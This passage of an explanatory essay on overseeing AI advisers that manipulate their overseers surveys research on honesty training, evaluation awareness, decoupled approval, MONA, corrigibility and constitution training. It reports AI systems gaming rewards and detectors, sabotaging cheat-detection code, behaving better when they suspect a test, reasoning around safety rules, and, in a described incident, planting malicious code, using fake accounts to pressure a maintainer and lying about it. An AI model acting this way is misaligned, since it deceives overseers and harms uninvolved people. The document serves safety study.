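| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
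| Asking the original model about its own answer | 0.776 |

The observer's advantage was especially large for sycophancy, where the model changes its moral judgement of a dispute to suit the user. Reading one conversation often won't reveal this, because it depends on what the model would have said to someone with a different opinion. The drought report has the same problem, because the official can't see the report the adviser would have written for someone immune to manipulation.

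Sharing parameters with the model seems to matter, since two larger models trained on the same data averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. But some of the tests were small, with just 40 cases of cheating on programming tasks, and the researchers tested only one model. When the observer reasoned before answering, it did no better than a capable outside model that also reasoned. The researchers also didn't try the observer on a model trained to have a hidden objective, which is where Dietz and colleagues succeeded.

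The experiments differ in how far their test cases went beyond what an overseer could have caught:

| Experiment | What the feedback covered | What the researchers tested | Could an overseer have caught it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns and colleagues | Tasks labelled by a weaker model, with mistakes | Correct answers to the same kinds of task | The weak supervisor couldn't, but people could |
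| Li and colleagues | Admitting factual errors | Admitting secret objectives | Rarely from the record of the task, easily from the instructions |
| Joglekar and colleagues | Reports on ordinary tasks | Confessing to other misbehaviour | Often unclear, and the model seldom hid it |
| Wang and colleagues | General honesty, or unrelated admissions | Lies, many of them trained in | Only by someone who knew the facts or the model's beliefs |
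| Dietz and colleagues | Admitting other kinds of fault | Admitting the use of invented biases | An outside model missed more than half |
| *Introspective Oversight* | Predicting and explaining ordinary behaviour | Detecting sycophancy, lies and cheating | Often, but less reliably than the observer |

These results suggest the commenter is too pessimistic, at least about models admitting their faults. Honesty has carried over to quite different topics and, in the work by Dietz and colleagues, to faults that a comparable outsider mostly missed. None of the experiments settles what happens when training also rewards a model for hiding the faults it should admit. Joglekar and colleagues came closest to testing this with the weak grader, but they kept the reward for confessing separate.

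### Admitting a fault and refraining from it

Training an adviser to admit that it buried the overruns doesn't necessarily stop it from burying them. Li and colleagues found that their training had no significant effect on how often GPT-4.1 completed its secret objectives or went undetected by a monitoring model. The model still shared the user's location, but told the truth about it when asked. Dietz and colleagues designed their reviewer so that it couldn't affect the original answer.

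Knowing that an action is wrong doesn't reliably prevent it either. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in simulations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

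Christiano gave a reason to expect this difference when he discussed his proposal with the commenter. He thought honest reports were more likely to generalise than good decisions, because putting what a model knows into words is roughly the same job whatever the topic, whereas no single rule covers every decision. Most of the evidence that honesty carries over is about what models say when asked, but most of the manipulation in the drought report comes from decisions, such as what to put on the first page.

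Models also rarely admit misbehaviour unless someone asks. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to human or AI monitors while they worked. On average, the models reported about 16% of the cases that called for it and none of the most serious ones. When they reported, they chose the least strict monitor. Stronger instructions to use the tools led to more reports, but still none about serious misbehaviour.

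The official could ask about every report and lower her rating whenever the adviser admitted to steering her. But that would penalize admissions, so the adviser might learn to stop making them. *Introspective Oversight* advises against training a model on its observer's reports for this reason. If she left the rating unchanged after an admission, as Joglekar and colleagues did, the adviser would have no reason to lie about the drought report. It would also have no reason to stop writing such reports, but she would at least know from its admissions when to read the annex.

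Some evidence suggests that bad habits also stay within the task where they were learned. Researchers asked Qwen 2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, to guess the sex of bloggers from their writing. It got 29% wrong, often with fluent arguments. They then trained one copy of the model on its wrong answers and another on its right ones. On most unrelated tests of honesty, the two copies changed in the same way. The effect on other topics was weak even when the researchers used persuasive wrong answers and could often recover the right one from the model's internal activity. If this holds more widely, an adviser rewarded for burying overruns might keep burying them but still answer truthfully when asked.

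### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence depends on the model behaving in the experiment as it would elsewhere. An adviser that has only learned not to get caught will do well in a test if it realises that somebody is checking. Christiano's design relies on a check that the experimenter can see but the model's trainers can't. If the model can tell it is in an experiment, it has reason to expect that somebody will check the untrained category too.

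Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for AISI, said that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

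A model may also suspect a test without writing anything down. In another of AISI's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed no working but solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Without showing working, earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably work out that it was being tested, so counting written suspicions may miss some.

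The model may not have behaved differently in all of the 96% of episodes, since it may have considered the possibility of a test and dismissed it, or decided that it made no difference. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to look for a stronger connection between its suspicion and its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved better because of its suspicion, or by how much.

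Suppose an adviser writes manipulative reports 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the developers' trials, they will see manipulation in only 0.8% of them (4% × 20%). If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will manipulate officials in 18% of cases (90% × 20%), more than 20 times the rate the developers saw.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the AISI simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even when a model says it believed everything was simulated. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model might be behaving well only for the evaluators.

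This problem affects the training experiments less than a simple safety test, because the experiments compare a model before and after training on the same tasks. If GPT-4.1 was equally likely to suspect a test both before and after, its suspicion can't explain why it started to admit its secret objectives. But it might have learned to be candid only when someone questions it like an examiner. Li and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions worked better than open ones, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

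The water authority could make its tests harder to recognise by drawing them from its own archive. Developers could give the adviser the engineering studies from a decision made years ago, in the format it sees every week, and compare its report with what an auditor has since discovered about the projects. The adviser would have few clues that this was a test, unless it had read about the decision during training.

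## Changing the feedback so that less depends on noticing

Honesty training leaves the official's ratings as they are and relies on the adviser to generalize beyond them. Developers can also change the ratings, either by arranging training so that manipulating the official earns the adviser no reward, even if nobody notices, or by helping her notice more of the manipulation. The first approach can work even if the official never notices manipulation, but she still has to give a sound rating at some point when the adviser hasn't influenced her.

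### Rating one action and carrying out another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant might learn to make her easier to satisfy, for example by changing her so that she is more inclined to rate everything highly. Ordinary training would reinforce this, because she gives each rating after the action has already affected her.

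Developers could describe every action to the overseer and collect her rating before the agent carries it out, which would put Demski's present judge into practice. But the agent would have to wait for her at every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait:

1. The agent draws an action, a, at random according to its current habits, then separately draws a second action, k, in the same way.
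2. It carries out a.
3. The overseer rates k.
4. Training adjusts how often the agent chooses k, according to the rating.

The rule for the adjustment is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here θ is the agent's parameters, α is the size of the adjustment and d is the rating the agent receives. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes k more likely in situation s. Training on approval without decoupling uses the same rule, except that k is always the action the agent has just taken.

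Suppose the water adviser can send a plain report, or send it with a cheerful note about the authority's finances that puts the official in a generous mood. Going by a description, she would give the plain report 5 and the version with the note 2. But reading the note adds 4 points to anything she rates that day. If she rates what the adviser did, the plain report gets 5 and the note gets 6, so training favours the note. With decoupling, and an adviser that chooses each option half the time, her ratings look like this:

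| What the adviser sends | Her rating if asked about the plain report | Her rating if asked about the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain report | 5 | 2 |
| Report with note | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 4 |

The plain report now wins by 3 points, the same gap as in her uninfluenced ratings. The note still inflates her ratings, but by the same amount in both columns, because the adviser chose what to ask about without regard to what it had sent. In the average adjustment, the inflation is multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s), which is always zero.

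Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent received each rating as the distance between two movable blocks, so it could change a rating by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
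| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning, with ratings the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that 6% is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came from training on approval of each action and ignoring later rewards, and the rest came from decoupling. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

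These experiments took their approval from a program that could already do the task, so they don't show whether people could give ratings this good. People may find decoupled ratings harder to give, since they have to judge actions whose results they will never see.

The proof also requires that influence add the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings more than those of other actions. Suppose the note persuades the official that such notes are good practice, so that it adds 4 points only to her ratings of notes. If the adviser sends notes with probability p, their average rating is 2 + 4p, while the plain report's stays at 5. Training then discourages notes when p is below three-quarters and favours them when p is above it. Uesato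 and colleagues suspect that their guarantee can survive when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

Decoupling alone doesn't teach the adviser to avoid influencing people. In the example, the adviser learns to avoid notes only because the official would give them a 2. If she saw no harm in the notes and gave both options a 5, the adviser would become indifferent between them. Uesato and colleagues likewise expect that their agents won't pursue tampering but won't actively avoid it either.

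### Rewarding each step separately

An adviser could also manipulate the official gradually, for example by sending her accurate but gloomy bulletins about rainfall for a year so that she would welcome a report recommending the reservoir. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the bulletins part of the credit for the report's high rating.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, cuts this link. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later rewards. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

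r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the second term is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. The bulletins would have to earn their ratings as bulletins.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a task that resembles the drought report. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, and the monitor rarely objected. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary was positive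 and cited a low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the summary was negative and cited the very little disposable income left by the same figures.

With MONA, the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, and changing the applicant's nationality no longer affected the outcome. MONA and ordinary training used the same ratings. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but wrote code that did better on tests it hadn't seen.

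The loan summaries show that training can teach an agent to slant true facts even when no one rewards slant directly. MONA could remove the indirect reward because the summary and the decision were separate steps, but the drought report is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy in a single reply as another example of a problem MONA can't solve.

Developers might divide the work into smaller steps, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The official could rate each paragraph of a report as soon as the adviser wrote it. The opening about the drought would then get no credit from the 9 that the finished report received, though she might still think it a sensible way to begin.

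The forecasts must also be independent of what happens later. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval for each summary was based on the decision that a fixed copy of the decision-maker made after receiving it. The model quickly went back to conveying nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely. The official would then have to be wary of the argument for the bulletin as well as the bulletin itself.

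MONA removes a reason for an agent to set up later manipulation, but it doesn't make the agent object to doing so. An agent that had acquired such a habit or aim elsewhere might keep it. MONA also keeps agents from learning excellent strategies that their overseers fail to appreciate in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

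### Removing the reason to resist correction

An adviser might also manipulate the official to stop her from retraining or replacing it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to rewrite an agent's goal to remove this incentive. The paper calls a goal "corrigible" in the narrower sense that it gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown or changes made through proper channels.

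Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the adviser, and there is an even chance that the official will call the task off, which is worth 0. The adviser can spend 1 unit of effort on a reassuring memo that stops her from considering it. Hudson's first step is to let the adviser refuse correction without penalty. The memo then wastes effort, because the adviser can get the same result by refusing, which takes none.

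The second move is to score each choice by what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting it:

new score = value if the agent refused + δ if it accepts.

With a bonus, δ, of 0.1, the scores are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memo, refuse correction | 10 | 10 |
| Memo, refuse correction | 9 | 9 |
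| Memo, accept correction | 9 | 9.1 |
| No memo, accept correction | 5 | 10.1 |

The adviser now does best by skipping the memo and accepting correction. Like a MONA agent, it looks only at the score of its next action, so it doesn't count what it may lose after a correction. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal is corrigible and leads to the same performance as the original until a correction arrives.

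In a small grid world, an agent heading for a target might cross one tile that sent a legitimate shutdown signal and another that sent an illegitimate one, and it could disable either. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate one, as intended. Agents trained in other ways almost never did, including those that earned a bonus for being shut down and those that had no option to refuse. In a second grid world, where an agent picked fruit, a large bonus for accepting changes worked nearly as well as the transformed goal, although the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it while seeking a correction. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models writing code. The models accepted shutdown and changes of goal, but they were given the transformed goal in their instructions, so these tests don't show whether training would instil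 it.

The memo is unattractive in the example only because it has a drawback for the adviser. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage ways of preventing correction that have no drawback, and a reassuring phrase in a report may have none. The result also depends on the adviser's original goal. If that goal is a high rating, the drought report still scores best after the transformation, because it earns that rating whether or not the official can correct the adviser.

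An adviser that accepts correction still needs someone to correct it. Hudson lists this among the limits of the approach, and it is particularly serious when manipulation goes unnoticed, because the official won't retrain an adviser whose reports she likes. The transformation removes the adviser's motive to manipulate her in order to avoid correction, but leaves its other motives as they were.

### When reading the proposal is enough to be manipulated

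Decoupled approval and MONA work best when an overseer can judge an action before it affects them. A person can read "push the block in front of the camera" and object while still able to see the hole. But the official has to read a report to judge it, so any manipulation in the report can influence her judgment.

Decoupling illustrates the problem. Suppose the official rates a draft of the drought report that the adviser will never send for a real decision. She still gives it a 9, whichever report the adviser sends. The inflation now comes from the draft she is rating, so it raises one column of the table but not the other and no longer cancels out.

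These methods can still deal with influence that carries over from one occasion to another. Decoupling prevents the adviser from benefiting by putting the overseer in a good mood, and MONA prevents it from benefiting by spending a year making her anxious about rain. Neither method addresses the effect of the text in front of her, and she needs more information or some help to judge that effect.

### Rating advice after its consequences

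The official would have more information in hindsight. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot learned to promise 8K televisions, used simulated purchases to provide that hindsight. After a simulated shopper decided what to buy, a language model generated the outcome, including whether the television met the shopper's requirement. The shopper then rated the conversation knowing the outcome.

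The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot can't improve the result by changing its claim. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot can't control the simulator's mistakes through what it says.

They then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one and gave a rating. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everybody gave a second rating.

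| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were at first almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one was on average worse than buying nothing. The participants weren't spending their own money on things they wanted, so real customers might ask harder questions. Still, the result partly answers the worry about simulated shoppers, since training on their hindsight produced a chatbot that served real people better.

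There is also some evidence that training with hindsight ratings made the chatbot somewhat more truthful in general, not only when selling televisions. On general tests of whether a model makes things up, the average score rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 with hindsight ratings, but fell to 0.43 with immediate ones. A measure of sycophancy improved slightly with hindsight ratings and got slightly worse with immediate ones. These changes are small, and the tests didn't cover advice that misleads without saying anything false.

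Hindsight corrects a rating only if the result exposes what was wrong. In the study, people who bought nothing got no new information, so a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have escaped a lower rating. Similarly, the water official won't see how the project she turns down would have worked out. A simulator could help more than reality does, by showing her both 20 years with the reservoir and 20 years with relined mains. But the developers would have to trust its forecasts of leaks, rainfall and building costs. If they could, the official might do better to consult the simulator before choosing.

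The loan summaries also support the warning from Farquhar and colleagues that an agent rewarded for results may learn to manipulate those results. These researchers would rather find other ways to improve the overseer's judgement of each step, and that seems the better priority for the water official too.

### Large pieces and small pieces

One option is to give the overseer AI assistants. In Christiano's scheme, iterated amplification, the overseer splits a hard question into parts, the assistants answer the parts, and she combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and copies of that AI become the assistants for the next round. An overseer with thousands of capable assistants could examine every figure in a report.

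The assistants can fail too, and Christiano's *universality and security amplification* separates two kinds of failure. If each member of a group occasionally misbehaves at random, a large group can outvote the one that does. But some inputs, which Christiano calls attacks, might mislead every member in the same way. His example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of Paul to sabotage the group's work, and would convince any other copy that saw it. He suggested showing each member only a small piece of the problem, too simple to contain an attack.

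Wei Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that this defence could remove the knowledge it was meant to protect. Dai compared the task of helping someone to translation. Good translators can't write down everything they know about two languages, and they use much of it only when they read a whole sentence in context. If ten people each translate a word or two without seeing the rest, nobody uses that knowledge.

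Dai thinks the same is true of being helpful and keeping a person in control. A human assistant forms a picture of the user from everything they know about her and about people in general, uses it to interpret her request, then weighs the request against her values and her need to stay in charge. Few people could explain how they do most of this. An overseer who sees only small pieces would take requests too literally, miss ambiguities without realising it and lack the judgement to balance competing considerations.

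The drought report shows both sides of the dilemma. A judge who reads all of it can sense that it favours the reservoir, but can also be swayed by its opening about drought and its use of a monthly price. If 100 judges read one sentence each, none will be swayed, but each will approve a sentence that is true and harmless on its own, and nobody will check the order of the sentences.

Dai considered a way out: the combined system could learn what helpfulness involves from books, recordings and questions to other people. One objection was that judges limited to small pieces would then contribute so little that developers might as well use ordinary machine learning. The other was that the same choice would come up again. If the AI learns from people through long conversations, it may corrupt them and then learn their corrupted ideas of what is helpful, but if it asks only short, simple questions,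 it won't learn enough. Dai concluded that an AI can't learn corrigibility safely, or at least that it wasn't clear how it could.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. He thought that much of what is lost by splitting work into small pieces is competence, which is different from corrigibility. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would disapprove. Christiano considered this a mistake that a competent agent would probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. Christiano thought this kind of behaviour much easier to rule out, since it requires the AI to do something extra.

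He hoped to find a core of simple reasoning that never introduces such behaviour, however many copies work together, and that understands the user better as the number of copies grows. He didn't expect the core to understand people well at the start. He also thought the way people phrase the pieces matters. Asking for the fastest way to make toast invites a plan that ignores everything but speed, so he would ask for a method together with its advantages and disadvantages. Similarly, the official's assistants could ask for a draft together with the ways it might mislead her, instead of the most convincing draft.

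A translation task can be split into pieces larger than single words. Assistants could list the plausible meanings of each half of a sentence, then work out how those meanings combine, searching a database for similar phrases if needed. Christiano had tried splitting up many hard tasks this way and found it very difficult to get stuck. But the full set of questions quickly becomes too large to write out, so his readers had to rely partly on his intuition.

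Dai acknowledged having seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, which Dai had thought included being good at modelling the user. Dai still doubted that an AI starting from such limited judges would learn to understand people soon enough to be both useful and safe. In April 2018, in the discussion under *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano agreed that nobody had precisely defined corrigibility or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

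Christiano's distinction helps when an adviser manipulates the official on purpose, because its work must include a step like "put the overruns where she won't look". A judge who sees only that step can object to it without reading the report or knowing much about persuasion. This check requires the adviser to work in steps that people can read, and Dai asked how they would stay readable once training had compressed them into a neural network. The check also wouldn't catch an adviser that buries overruns out of habit, because its steps would contain no mention of hiding anything, so somebody would still have to judge the report.

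### Preparing the judges and giving the adviser an opponent

One commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argued that judges who see little during the work can still prepare beforehand. AI safety researchers could spend years writing them a manual, training them and testing them with trick questions, all while no AI is trying to mislead anyone. Dai objected that judges who follow such a manual on small pieces of work would act as "human transistors", and that developers might as well program the rules into a computer. The manual might still be quite useful to the official. A rule to convert all prices to the same unit would defeat one of the adviser's tricks, whether a person or a computer applied it. But like any list of forbidden methods, the manual would cover only tricks that its writers had thought of.

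Another commenter described a version in which an opposing expert finds the problem and points it out, so the judge doesn't have to find it. The same idea underlies debate, where two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. An opponent could read the whole drought report and tell the official that the history of overruns is in an annex and that the two prices use different units. She could check both claims in a few minutes without reading the whole report herself.

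Having an opponent challenge the adviser is probably the most promising response to Dai's dilemma, though some of the risk of manipulation then comes from the opponent. An opponent rewarded for persuading the overseer has the same incentive as the adviser to arrange evidence. The overseer is better protected if each system gains by exposing what the other has done, but she still has to decide which of two persuasive systems to believe.

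Assistance also has to improve as the system it checks becomes more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models arrangements with several levels of oversight and calculates how many levels give the best chance of success. It measures differences in ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against a weaker opponent. In its numerical examples, oversight of a system 400 points stronger than the original overseer succeeded less than 52% of the time, and the rate fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from a general model of oversight, so we can't use them to estimate how often an assisted official would catch a slanted report.

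Even a success rate near one half would exceed the one-quarter threshold from the earlier invented ratings, provided the failures were random. If the failures are predictable, better assistance still leaves the adviser fewer kinds of manipulation to choose from, and may make those harder to discover in training. But the adviser learns not to manipulate her at all only if the assistants miss nothing it can learn to exploit, or if it generalises from what they catch to what they miss.

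## Whether a disposition taught from written principles survives faulty feedback

Before anyone rates its work, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about manipulation, including consumer advice on sales tricks, plays about schemers and arguments over whether a politician's speech was misleading. It may therefore be able to identify what is wrong with the drought report even if no official has ever given such a report a low rating. Developers can build on this by writing down how they want the model to behave and training it on that description. A principle such as "don't create a false impression through what you emphasise" applies to the reports that fool the official as well as to the ones she sees through.

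### Training on a constitution

Anthropic does this with its constitution for Claude, which forbids both manipulation and misleading emphasis. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and has Claude produce much of the material, including documents that help a model learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. For the water adviser, this material might include an essay on why costs should appear in the same units, a conversation with an undecided official, a plain report, and a ranking that puts it above the drought report.

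This doesn't use the official's ratings, so her blind spots can't distort it. The model doing the ranking may have blind spots too, and it won't penalize a report for burying a history of overruns unless it checks the annex. But it doesn't have to find the fault if it wrote the slanted report itself as a bad example.

Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, partly because Anthropic expects unexplained rules to generalise badly. For example, if developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations. Similarly, an adviser that learned an unexplained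 ban on dramatic openings might conclude that some openings get it into trouble. If it understood that the ban exists so that officials can decide for themselves, it would also have a reason not to manipulate them through the annex.

In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic uses firm rules for only a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. It also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic warns that Claude may not live up to these principles.

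### Rewarding what the principles forbid

A model that has learned such principles may still go through training that rewards breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens to such a model in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They started with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model rarely showed the last two preferences, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

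The model first learned from synthetic documents about the rules. It then learned, without seeing the constitution, from answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with access to it. Finally, a Claude model rewarded it for answers that followed the rules. By the end, the trained model nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm, but only when it answered harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. They penalised it for answering the same requests when they were written in plain words. The water official similarly punishes flattery in her ratings but rewards evidence arranged in ways she doesn't notice.

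Without constitution training, the share of disguised requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. For models trained on a constitution, the share had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model was after the same training. When Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, harmful answers still reached 65%. The delay didn't come from the rule against harm, because harmful answers rose about as slowly in a model trained on a constitution without that rule. Putting the constitution back in the model's instructions afterwards didn't restore the refusals.

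The models still remembered the rule. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that it didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. One model reasoned that a shiv, a makeshift knife, was "just a small weapon". Another reasoned that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because the crime was non-lethal. One constitution said that the model was not the right party to consider arguments for an exception, however compelling, but the model trained on it still argued for exceptions.

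These models reinterpreted their principles much as Yudkowsky feared a corrigible AI would, though they are far less intelligent than the AI he had in mind. Their training may partly explain this, because the example answers came from a model prompted to consider the constitution as it reasoned, and a model with that habit has to write something about a rule before breaking it.

### Cheating that monitors miss

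In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They then measured how often the models cheated on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on a constitution also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of the training consisted of questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric.

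Three AI monitors then looked for the cheating. On one of the two sets of tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the cheating by the constitution-trained models than by the original. The rule against gaming evaluations had specifically forbidden tailoring work to the blind spots of whoever checks it. Khursheed and colleagues think the models were cheating on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, which needn't mean they were hiding it. Either way, an official relying on such a monitor would have fewer of the bad reports flagged.

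Some of what the constitution taught survived. On short writing tasks unlike the programming ones, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on a test of factual questions, but the constitution-trained models hardly changed. Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the effects of training on principles lasted through later training. They suggest the effects lasted because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

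So it matters whether the official merely misses manipulation or prefers it. If she rated the drought report and the plain report the same, an adviser that had learned to avoid manipulation would have no incentive to change. But she rates the drought report two points higher, so the adviser's situation is closer to that of the models that learned to reason their way around their rules.

The reasons a constitution gave for its rules made little difference. One constitution gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on the three were about equally harmful afterwards and made excuses about equally often. Two other studies from 2026, *Model Spec Midtraining* and *Teaching Claude Why*, had found that explaining the reasons or values behind rules helped. In *Model Spec Midtraining*,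 it helped by making models less likely to reinterpret the rules.

The new result is weaker evidence against Anthropic's approach than it looks. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model on each constitution, and American commercial advantage is an odd reason to refuse to help someone make a weapon. The later training also often weakened the preference for America, which supported the other rules. A reason that already appears throughout the model's training text, such as people's interest in making their own decisions, might survive later training better.

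### Misconduct that spreads from cheating

Rewarding one kind of misconduct can also make a model worse in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a model that had only learned to predict text and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make a program stop early with a signal that the grader counted as success.

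The model learned to cheat, as MacDiarmid and colleagues expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about concealing its goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Nobody had rewarded it for these other behaviors. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

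Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the cheating from spreading to other misconduct. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in general, and that cheating with permission doesn't carry that association, much as bluffing in poker doesn't make someone a liar. This resembles Anthropic's argument about unexplained rules, because in both cases a model forms a view of what kind of agent it is from the behaviour that training rewards.

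How the model receives the permission seems to matter. According to Khursheed and colleagues, a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny found that training a model on documents that present cheating as acceptable did not stop misconduct from spreading once the model learned to cheat. Misconduct also does not always spread this far. In Khursheed and colleagues' own experiments, the rate of extreme misconduct on unrelated topics stayed close to zero, although the models took harmful actions somewhat more often in simulated office work.

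The water adviser's developers could use the same remedy by telling the adviser during training that the official's ratings are known to favour slanted reports, and that they want to see which reports she rates highest. They would only have to suspect that her ratings were faulty, not know which reports had fooled her. However, the adviser would still learn to write slanted reports, and the developers would be relying on it to stop once they withdrew the permission.

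### The maintainer and the fake accounts

In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, a model that Anthropic had trained to avoid manipulation manipulated a real person. The model, Claude Mythos 5, was trying to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried the permitted methods first, failed, and then looked for software that the target network might use. It chose a project run by a developer who was not involved in the test.

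Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code, then used fake accounts to pressure the developer to approve it. When an outside reviewer pointed out the problem, Mythos 5 called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

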